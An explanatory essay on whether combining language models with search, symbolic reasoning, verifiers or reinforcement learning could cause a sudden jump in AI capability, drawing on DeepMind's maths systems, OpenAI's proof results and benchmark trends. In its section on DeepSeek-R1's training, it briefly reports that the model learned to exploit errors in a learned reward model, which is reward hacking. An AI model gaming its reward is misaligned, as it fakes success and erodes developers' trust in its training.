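# Could combining language models with other AI methods cause a jump in capability, and how soon?

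## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Large language models (LLMs) are the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The largest AI companies rely mainly on them in pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Some researchers doubt that LLMs alone will be enough. They think LLMs lack some component, which may already exist in another branch of AI research or may not have been invented yet, and that capability could jump once someone combines it with LLMs. Others expect ordinary improvement of LLMs to be enough, or expect new components to arrive one at a time without a jump. The dispute matters for forecasts because a missing component could mean a long stall, a sudden jump, or a stall followed by a jump.

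### How developers make an LLM

An LLM starts as a transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, with up to hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer runs the network over a very large body of text and has it predict each next piece from the pieces before. The network assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 0.69 when the probability is 1 in 2 and 2.30 when it is 1 in 10. Knowledge of grammar, facts and technique reduces this error, so the weights come to encode a good deal of each.

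Further training then makes the model useful. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind staff, describes several stages of this training, including training on instructions and reinforcement learning, after which the developer freezes the weights. These later stages used to be a minor addition to pretraining, but according to the paper, over the past year they have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or even more.

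Because its weights are frozen, a model in use can draw on the text in front of it, including documents it has fetched and notes it has written, but its weights retain nothing from the conversation. Continual learning, meaning lasting learning from experience after the main training has ended, is therefore high on most lists of what LLMs lack. Another common criticism is that neural networks need too much experience to learn. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the news site Transformer, compares a Florida learner driver's 50 supervised hours with the more than 200 million miles covered so far by Waymo's driving system, which is not an LLM.

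### The other families of methods

Search means trying many candidate steps or answers and following up the promising ones. According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, the tree of possible moves in Go contains about 10<sup>170</sup> positions, so Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks to pick the few moves worth examining. With an LLM, the candidates can be proofs, programs or lines of reasoning.

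Symbolic reasoning works from explicit rules and logic. The Cyc project, begun in 1984, holds more than 25 million hand-written statements such as "a daughter is a child", from which a program draws conclusions that a person can check step by step. Symbolic systems have limited coverage because much of what people know is hard to write as rules. Systems that combine neural networks with rules, logic or programs are called neurosymbolic AI.

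Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error, in which actions that earn reward become more likely. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess this way, without copying human games. LLM developers now apply RL to mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. This has produced reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

Evolutionary search keeps a pool of candidate programs or designs, makes altered copies, scores them and repeats the process with the best. In AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, an LLM writes the alterations. Genewein and colleagues credit the system with finding faster ways to multiply matrices.

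A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. An agent with one can simulate an action before taking it. Google's Genie 3, for instance, turns a written prompt into a scene that an agent can move around in for a few minutes.

A hybrid system combines an LLM with a component of another kind, such as a search procedure, a proof checker or a planner. *Neurosymbolic AI* (d’Avila Garcez, 2025) distinguishes these hybrids from a deeper integration, in which researchers build the logic into the network's structure or training objective. Most systems that have made headlines are hybrids.

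### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who say that LLMs need help from other methods may be claiming that LLMs alone are not enough for AGI, that some combination would be enough, or that the combination would arrive suddenly. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

Many researchers think LLMs alone are not enough. Scientific American reports that when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members in 2025 whether neural networks alone would reach human-level intelligence, the vast majority said no. Genewein and colleagues also describe a "relatively broad consensus" that the current approach falls short. But the two groups differ on what is missing, which makes their agreement less useful for forecasting than it looks. Most of the association's members wanted a large symbolic AI component, while Genewein and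 colleagues list longer memory, continual learning and better training for agents, all of which could come from neural networks.

The claim that a combination would be enough is much stronger, and some leading advocates of combining methods do not make it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, calls the neurosymbolic approach a starting point and "not a panacea". Joining two methods can also fail outright. Marcus and Doug Lenat, the founder of Cyc, once had GPT-3 translate an English question about touching a blue object into Cyc's logical language. The output looked right at first, but it represented the date as touching the object.

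The claim that the combination would arrive suddenly is only about timing. If LLMs lack four ingredients and developers add one every eighteen months, LLMs alone would have been insufficient and the combination sufficient, yet the record of progress might show no break. Genewein and colleagues note that past gains in the efficiency of AI algorithms came largely from the accumulation of many small changes, with few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer. Progress can also be fast without being sudden. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes a discontinuous takeoff from a fast but continuous one. A sudden jump also need not reach AGI, since a new method could sharply increase capability in mathematics alone.

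### How large a jump has to be

AI Impacts, a research group that looks to the history of technology for evidence about AI, measures a sudden advance, or "discontinuity", by how many years earlier it appeared than it would have on the previous trend. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. A quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been growing by 2 a year, and a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

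AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) calls a jump moderate if it puts progress 10 to 100 years ahead of the earlier trend, and large if it puts it at least 100 years ahead. Both count as "substantial". A jump is "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly broke from it. AI Impacts found large, robust jumps in 12 of the 38 trends it examined, but it had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the true frequency is probably lower. Neither of its AI cases, chess program ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition, contained even a moderate jump. AlexNet, the 2012 network that drew the field toward deep learning, was less than ten years ahead of the image recognition trend, though that trend had only two years of earlier data.

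AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity, ten years of progress at once, is very high for LLMs. The transformer is nine years old, so at a steady rate such a jump would exceed all the progress the field has made since 2017. A jump of two or three years would upset most forecasts but fall below the threshold. It therefore makes sense to keep AI Impacts' unit without its threshold. A step change here means a gain well above the earlier trend, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate.

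A new method can also change the rate of progress without immediately changing the level of capability. Suppose the best AI system scores 100 on a test, and the best score rises by 10 points a year. One new method might add 30 points at once, after which the score again rises by 10 a year. Another might add nothing at first but double the yearly gain to 20.

| Years after the invention | No new method | One-time rise in level | Lasting rise in rate |
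|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 130 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 140 | 120 |
| 3 | 130 | 160 | 160 |
| 6 | 160 | 190 | 220 |
| 10 | 200 | 230 | 300 |

The one-time rise puts the field three years ahead of the old trend and keeps it there. The faster rate moves it a further year ahead every year, so after ten years it is ten years ahead. In year three both columns show 160, so nobody could tell from that year's scores alone which kind of method had arrived. AI Impacts' measure is of limited help here because it registers changes of level. With yearly readings, the one-time rise scores as a jump of three years. The faster rate scores as a jump of one year, then another, and after that AI Impacts would treat it as a new trend. The measure therefore barely registers the faster rate, although it matters more in the long run.

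History has examples of both sudden jumps and faster rates of progress, sometimes from the same event. In 1987 a new superconducting material raised the maximum temperature at which superconductors work by 140 years' worth of progress at once, and AI Impacts links it to an increase in the yearly gain from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft put the airspeed record 19 years ahead of trend, and the record's yearly growth rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour.

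### Evolution or paradigm shift

Genewein and colleagues divide future changes in method into evolutions of the current paradigm and paradigm shifts. The current paradigm, described above, is to pretrain a large transformer on human data, train it further, freeze it, and then supplement it in use with tools, retrieval and extra computation. They count as evolutions topics that already have a large research community working on frontier-scale models, such as continual learning and far longer memory. A paradigm shift is a change in the basic architecture or learning method. Their speculative examples include networks of spiking neurons on brain-like hardware and pretraining by RL instead of text prediction. They expect that any shifts will come when evolution of the current paradigm reaches its limits, and they consider shifts nearly impossible to predict.

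Paradigm shifts are hard to distinguish from the evolution of present systems, even within the paper itself. It lists explicit representations of world models among the possible paradigm shifts, then a few paragraphs later lists robust internal world models as a research direction in the evolution of present systems. Part of the problem is that the paper's test for evolution is how many people are working on an idea, and that number changes as soon as the idea looks promising.

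Existing systems are also hard to classify. In September 2024 OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, an early reasoning model, as "a new large language model trained with reinforcement learning". Its successor, o3, followed in December, and a forum post titled *o3* quotes OpenAI describing it as "powered by further scaling up RL beyond o1". By that description, o3 is an LLM with more of the same training. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle test on which o3 did unexpectedly well, instead described an LLM-guided search through possible programs written in ordinary language. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he held that it overcame a fundamental limit of the LLM paradigm, but acknowledged that he was guessing at the mechanism. The programmer Simon Willison, in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (2024),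 was unsure whether o3 and o1 still counted as LLMs.

People also disagree about whether Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is neurosymbolic. It consists of an LLM inside a harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. After the harness's source code leaked, Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, pointed to a 3,167-line file at its centre with 486 branch points. He called Claude Code neurosymbolic and said the paradigm had changed. A sceptic could answer that all software is full of if-then branches. Under d'Avila Garcez's narrower test, an agent that runs the code its LLM writes is neurosymbolic once symbol manipulation is part of the system, but an LLM is not neurosymbolic just because its inputs and outputs are symbols.

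In most cases, a system's components determine whether it is an LLM or a hybrid. A single network that writes out its working and then an answer is an LLM, even if the working resembles a search. A system that adds a separate program to search, check or execute is a hybrid, such as Claude Code. OpenAI did not publish the details needed to classify o3. In its most expensive test, o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, so some procedure had to turn those attempts into a submission, but nobody outside OpenAI knew how much that procedure contributed to the result.

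How broadly someone defines "LLM" affects their forecast. Someone who uses the term narrowly will count o3 and Claude Code as proof that LLMs alone were not enough, and as a sign that the era of combinations has begun, while someone who uses it broadly will count them as proof that LLMs keep improving. The two can agree on every test score and still disagree about whether a missing component has been found.

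### The main positions

Some in the industry expect LLMs to be automating AI research within a year or two, according to Transformer, in which case LLMs might invent whatever they lack. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still needed. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the age of scaling has given way to another age of research. Yann LeCun left Meta and is building world models at his company AMI Labs because he believes scaling LLMs will not lead to human-level AI. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on RL, has founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn from their own experience without imitating people.

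Marcus wants neural networks joined to symbolic reasoning, explicit knowledge and world models. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, thinks adding hand-crafted symbolic parts is probably a mistake, because general methods with more computing power have repeatedly beaten them. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, expects general capability to come abruptly from a new learning algorithm. The blogger Scott Alexander asks how long the next breakthrough might take to arrive, and how much longer it might take to have its effect.

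## Language models that propose answers and programs that check them

The hybrid systems with the best-documented results combine a language model with a verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed answer is correct. The model generates candidates, and the verifier scores or rejects them. Some systems then give the user the best candidate. Others put good candidates into the next prompt for the model to improve, or train the model on them so that its later attempts are better. Google DeepMind has built four well-known systems of this kind: FunSearch, AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve. Their main results are in mathematics.

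### How much a verifier can add

A perfect verifier can make a system reliable even if its model usually fails, provided the model can make enough attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem once in every 1,000 attempts. Without a way to tell which answer is correct, it is useless on that problem. With a perfect verifier, the system succeeds if at least one attempt does. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. With p = 0.001, that chance is 9.5% for 100 attempts, 63% for 1,000 and 99.995% for 10,000.

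Real attempts are less independent than this. If a model lacks an idea that the problem requires, p is zero and extra attempts add nothing. This is one reason to feed good candidates back into the prompt, since a program that partly solves the problem may give the model a realistic chance of finding the next step.

The verifier also has to be very accurate. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts it will accept the 10 right answers along with about 100 of the 9,990 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right. More attempts do not help, because both numbers grow together. A stricter verifier helps, and so does a better model, as these shares of accepted answers that are right show:

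| Model's success rate per attempt | Verifier accepts 1 in 100 wrong answers | Verifier accepts 1 in 10,000 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99.9% |

Finally, checking has to be fast. A computer can run 10,000 one-second checks in under three hours, but 10,000 week-long laboratory experiments run one after another would take about 192 years.

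### Evolving programs with FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, from 2023, works on problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to score. Its best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points with no three on a line, chosen from a grid in which every coordinate has three possible values. The goal is to find the largest such set. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points. *X-evolve* (2025), which presents a later system of the same kind, puts the number of ways to choose 512 of them at about 10<sup>779</sup>.

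In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues searched for rules for building cap sets instead of searching through the sets themselves. They wrote a short program that builds a cap set one point at a time, always adding the permitted point with the highest priority, and left only the rule for assigning priorities to the LLM. The starting rule gave every point a priority of zero. In each round, FunSearch shows the LLM two of the better rules so far, in order of score, and has it write the next version. An ordinary program then runs the new rule, counts the points in the resulting set, and discards any rule that crashes, takes too long or breaks the constraints. The remaining rules go into a database divided into separate populations, which keeps the search from settling too early on one approach. Periodically, FunSearch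 deletes the worse half of the populations and restarts them from the best rules in the others.

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the record of 496, after about a million samples from an LLM whose weights did not change. In three to seven dimensions it only matched the known records. It also raised the lower bound on a constant that describes how fast cap sets grow with dimension, from 2.2180 to 2.2202. People helped with the improved bound by noticing a symmetry in an early program and restricting the search to symmetric solutions.

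Whether FunSearch's result was a step change depends on the baseline. The bound rose by 0.0007 between 2004 and 2022, and at that pace FunSearch's gain of 0.0022 would have taken more than 50 years. If the baseline starts in 1994, the earlier pace is about seven times faster, and the gain equals about eight years of progress. *X-evolve* later raised the bound to 2.2203, a pace close to the 2004–2022 pace. On this measure, FunSearch seems to have produced a single jump without lastingly speeding up progress. The bound remains far below the proven upper limit of 2.756.

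The LLM's role was modest. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe it as a source of varied, correctly written programs with occasionally interesting ideas, and they found that the choice of LLM made little difference. The same loop also produced a practical result in bin packing, where a program must put each item into a container as it arrives and use as few containers as possible. On simulated batches of 100,000 items, FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more containers than the theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for a standard rule.

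AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, depends more on the quality of the LLM. It can rewrite whole files with hundreds of lines of code, while FunSearch changed one short function, and it needs thousands of LLM samples instead of millions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains how AlphaEvolve gets around the slowness of LLMs. The LLM writes a program that searches for a solution, rather than one that outputs a solution directly. AlphaEvolve runs that program for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and scores it by the best solution it finds. A single LLM call can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates.

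Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short in some. They acknowledge that experts using conventional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements. AlphaEvolve's advantage was that it could be applied to many problems, because preparing each one usually took no more than a few hours. On one easy problem, many runs with a cheap LLM beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder one, the cheap LLM never found the most elaborate constructions, as one would expect when each attempt has a near-zero chance of success.

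The few hours of preparation may not be enough in other fields. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a paper on how experts work with AlphaEvolve, reports that some spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would steer it toward valid solutions. Much of the difference probably arises because a well-known mathematical problem often has an agreed measure of success, whereas these experts often discovered what to measure only after experiments had begun.

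Groups outside DeepMind can also use this method. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Any jump in capability from this method would therefore probably spread quickly.

### Geometry and the question of which half does the work

Solving many geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, requires adding a point or line that the problem does not mention. In AlphaGeometry, a symbolic engine applies rules of geometry and algebra until it proves the theorem or runs out of deductions. If it runs out, a language model proposes an extra point, such as the midpoint of a side, and the engine tries again. Because the engine makes every deduction, a bad suggestion wastes time but should not produce a false proof. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024),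 in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, trained the language model from scratch on 100 million artificial theorems and proofs generated by the engine, so it handles only geometry.

They tested AlphaGeometry on 30 olympiad problems and compared it with partial versions and rivals:

| Solver | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Wu's method, the best earlier program, which uses algebra | 10 |
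| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Symbolic engine with GPT-4 proposing points | 15 |
| Symbolic engine with rules of thumb written by people | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

A general LLM combined with a symbolic engine, the kind of hybrid many advocates have in mind, solved only one more problem than the engine alone, while a specially trained model with the engine solved eleven more. So at that time, combining the two methods helped much only when the language model was trained for the task.

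Later work casts doubt on even the specialist's contribution. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024), purely symbolic methods solved 21 of the same 30 problems, and adding AlphaGeometry brought the total to 27. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that adding extra points at random solved 25, as many as AlphaGeometry, and that better rules for choosing them solved 28. On this test, at least, the language model was replaceable. Programming mistakes can also make an exact verifier unreliable. The same paper raises the possibility that such mistakes led to erroneous proofs in AlphaGeometry, so its team had an olympiad gold medallist check their own system's proofs by hand.

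AlphaGeometry 2 solved 84% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54% for the first version (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025, *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*). Much of this gain came from a richer formal language, which raised the share of problems the system could express from 66% to 88%. The first version solved about 82% of the problems it could express, and the second solved about 95%. If the success rate had stayed at 82%, the richer language alone would have raised the total from 54% to about 72%, more than half of the gain.

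### AlphaProof and the 2024 olympiad

Geometry has its own engines, but most of mathematics needs a more general checker, such as Lean, a programming language for proofs. The user states a theorem and enters commands that each change what remains to be proved, and a small trusted program checks the finished proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which builds proofs in Lean much as AlphaZero played chess. Its neural network takes the current state of a proof, suggests commands to try next, and estimates how many steps remain. A search program uses these estimates to choose which lines of proof to pursue, and Lean carries out each command or rejects it.

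The DeepMind team first trained the network on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 proof steps written by people. The main training needed far more problems than anyone had written in Lean, so the team had an LLM translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Mistranslations did little harm, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements. Every verified result then became training data. AlphaProof therefore uses the verifier both to guide the search for a proof and to improve the network that proposes the steps.

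For the hardest problems, AlphaProof repeats the training on a small scale. It generates many variants of the target problem, such as simpler cases and generalisations, and trains on those before returning to the original. This works, but the computing power required climbs steeply. On a collection of past IMO problems without geometry, AlphaProof solved 33% with two minutes per problem on one of Google's AI chips, 44% with 12 hours, and 58% with the equivalent of 500 days, which is 1,000 times as much computing power as the 12-hour runs used.

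AlphaProof solved 28% of problems from the Putnam, a mathematics contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, at the two-minute setting, while the best rival in the comparison had solved about 5%. The amount of computing the rival systems used was not available, so the gap may be partly due to differences in computing.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, and Google DeepMind (2024) said this was the first time an AI system had reached silver-medal level. The best earlier systems could usually solve only a small fraction of the easiest past problems, so this was a jump in capability in olympiad mathematics.

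Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof. It took two to three days on each of the three problems it solved, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours for the whole contest. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, the team had Gemini generate hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems.

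### Where checking is hard

All four systems depend on conditions that few tasks meet. Romera-Paredes and colleagues list three for FunSearch: an efficient way to evaluate candidates, a score that registers small improvements, and a part of the program that can be improved separately from the rest. They excluded theorem proving because a proof is either complete or not, which provides no measure of partial progress. AlphaProof addressed this with its learned estimate of the steps remaining, but it still needed Lean to check the finished proof. Georgiev and colleagues found a similar limit in AlphaEvolve, which does best when the score changes smoothly as a solution improves and sometimes struggles otherwise.

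The approach might extend beyond mathematics to planning. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues argue that LLMs cannot plan reliably alone but can be useful in a larger system. In their LLM-Modulo design, the LLM drafts a plan, separate critics test it against the requirements and return any problems they find, and the LLM revises the plan until it passes or time runs out. Such a system can guarantee only what the critics can test. In travel planning, which the paper takes up as a case, a program can confirm that an itinerary stays within budget and that the trains connect, but not that the traveller will enjoy it.

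Most professional work is divided in the same way. Tests can check much of what a programmer writes, though code that passes may still have bugs or a poor design. It may take years to find out whether a business strategy or a diplomatic proposal worked, and even then people may disagree. In these fields a developer can still use another LLM as the checker. But if that LLM accepts one wrong answer in 100, and good answers are as rare as in the arithmetic above, only 9% of the answers it accepts will be right.

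### Whether the hybrids kept their lead

A year after AlphaProof's silver medal, OpenAI tested an experimental reasoning model on the 2025 IMO problems. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without a proof checker, code or internet access. Three former IMO medallists graded them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold*. OpenAI said it was a general model with no olympiad-specific training.

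| | DeepMind's hybrids, 2024 | OpenAI's general model, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Score out of 42 | 28 | 35 |
| Problems solved out of 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Form of the problems | AlphaProof's in Lean, translated by experts | Ordinary language |
| Time | Two to three days for each AlphaProof solution | Two sessions of four and a half hours |
| Checking of proofs | Lean and a geometry engine | Three human graders |

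Google also reached gold-medal level in 2025 with Deep Think, a reasoning system based on Gemini, so OpenAI's result was not a fluke. OpenAI's result did surprise people, as prediction markets had put the chance of an AI gold medal by the end of 2025 at under 20%, though on slightly stricter criteria. Hubert and colleagues' paper on AlphaProof, published that November, still described the IMO as out of reach for current LLMs.

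The comparison is imperfect because the two years had different problems, OpenAI arranged its own grading, and the company did not disclose how much computing power the model used. Marcus, who sees systems such as AlphaProof as support for neurosymbolic AI, called the result impressive but asked what had changed in the model's architecture and how much each problem had cost to solve. Still, a general model overtook the specialised hybrid within a year, without experts to translate the problems. The hybrid's jump in capability was therefore brief and limited to olympiad mathematics.

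A defender of hybrids can answer that verification still played a part. Reasoning models learn from problems with checkable answers, so some of the benefit of checking ends up in their weights. OpenAI's model also seems to have had some ability to judge its own work. It gave no answer to the sixth problem, and Scientific American discussed this with OpenAI's researchers as a step toward stopping LLMs from making things up. The arithmetic above also implies that a better proposer can rely on a weaker verifier, because a model that is often right needs fewer attempts, and an imperfect judge can safely filter them.

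However, general models have only partly matched the hybrids. Expert graders had to check OpenAI's proofs, whereas a program verified AlphaProof's. Relying on graders mattered little in a contest with six problems, but it became a serious limitation once people began using the models for research.

### Machine-checked proofs from general models

In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems from specialists in different areas of mathematics. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to check without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after feedback from experts, OpenAI thought at least five of the ten were probably right, but that experts had found a mistake in one the company had been confident about.

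Three months later, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the model as an LLM trained for general reasoning. Even a notable open problem apparently no longer required a system built only for mathematics.

In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results on long-standing open problems by an internal version of its Astra model. Astra found the arguments, people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and Astra then translated each argument into Lean. AlphaProof, by contrast, had searched for proofs inside Lean from the start. OpenAI used Lean mainly to give people a reason to trust the proofs rather than to find them. Quartz (2026) noted that the ten Lean files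 contained none of the placeholders that mark an unproved step.

Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems the model had tried without success, which makes it hard to tell how selective the list of ten results was. Mathematicians told Scientific American that one of the results was less novel than it first appeared, because its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. A co-author of the 2019 paper nevertheless called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Combining known ideas into a new theorem is a large part of what mathematicians do. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google have announced advances too.

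The largest release came on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of results, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the claimed results. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Another would rule out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in a region where mathematicians have long hoped to exclude them.

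OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model. The ratio of 372 to 4,000, about 9%, is not a success rate because OpenAI chose which results to publish, and one family can contain several results or several proofs of the same result. A fair comparison with earlier systems would require the outcome for every problem.

Nobody outside OpenAI has verified most of these claims, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* stresses, and OpenAI warns that results without a Lean version may contain errors. Some errors came to light within a day. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7 because of a sign error and had revised 14 others. OpenAI had consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to publish, but Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos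 matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) notes that the group did not endorse the proofs. The group has also asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that researchers cannot use.

About 42% of the main results have a Lean version so far. For those, readers can be confident that the conclusion follows from the assumptions as written in Lean, but they still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem. Mistranslations were harmless in AlphaProof's training, but here one would mean that the model had proved a different result. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or important. For the other 58%, mathematicians have to do all the checking themselves, which usually takes months or years for a major result.

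## Reinforcement learning added to language models, and what it did to the pace of progress

AlphaProof showed that a developer can use a verifier to train a model as well as to filter its answers. OpenAI's o1, released on September 12, 2024, applied a similar idea to a general-purpose LLM. No other combination of an LLM with an older method is as well documented. Several groups were already tracking LLM capabilities when o1 came out, so we can estimate how much it changed the trend.

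### The training loop

OpenAI has not published the details of o1's training. The best-known public account of a similar model is *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek first made R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a base model, meaning a network that has only been through pretraining, and then made a more polished version called R1. Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces it to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3.

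In each training step, R1-Zero received 32 questions and wrote 16 responses to each, giving its working before the final answer. A program then scored each response by fixed rules that did not assess the working itself. For a mathematics question, it compared the final answer with the known one, and for a programming problem, it ran the code on test cases. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, with a separate reward for using the required layout.

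The program then compared each answer with the others to the same question. If r is the reward for an answer, its "advantage" A is

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, leaving aside the layout reward. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success counts for more. Training adjusts the weights to make answers with positive advantages more probable and the rest less probable. A cap limits the size of each update, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

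If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem once in 10 attempts will have at least one success in 81% of groups of 16, but a model that solves it once in 1,000 attempts will have one in only 1.6% of groups. RL therefore works best on problems the model can already solve some of the time.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the final figure to 86.7%. R1-Zero's answers also became much longer during training, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of long reasoning to copy. It increasingly checked its own steps and tried alternative approaches,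 and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often.

R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek added several thousand readable examples, further RL, and rewards for helpfulness and safety. In its tests of intermediate versions, the RL stage focused on reasoning improved maths and programming more than general chat. The AIME score rose from 59% to 74%, and the score on a programming test called Aider rose from 7% to 26%. The score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat answers, rose only from 50% to 56%.

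### What has changed since R1

R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because they were hard to check automatically, and did little RL on software engineering because each test took too long. Other developers have since applied RL much more widely. According to Transformer, models now practise in environments with automatically checked tasks, and this training accounts for much of their recent progress in coding, computer use and reasoning. Reasoning models have also become the norm. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model.

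RL remains difficult to use on tasks without a reliable check. No fixed rule can score an essay, so DeepSeek trained another model to predict which answers people would prefer. But when DeepSeek trained R1 on such a model's scores for too long, R1 learned to exploit the scoring errors, a problem known as reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final RL stage.

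### How large the jump was

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one score for each model. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a point has no meaning on its own, but the index is useful for comparing a gain with earlier gains.

On Epoch AI's figures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record at 130.0 from June 20, 2024. OpenAI released two versions of o1 on September 12, and the higher-scoring one, o1-mini, reached 136.6. Converting that 6.6-point gain into years of progress means dividing it by an earlier rate, and Epoch AI's data to December 2025 supply two reasonable choices. A line fitted from December 2021 to April 2024 rises by 8.3 points a year, while the record rose by only 3.3 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AI Impacts' method then subtracts the time that passed between the Claude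 3.5 Sonnet and o1 releases, 84 days or 0.23 years.

| Earlier rate | Time the gain would have taken | Time that passed | Jump ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 points a year | 0.8 years | 0.23 years | 0.6 years |
| 3.3 points a year | 2.0 years | 0.23 years | 1.8 years |

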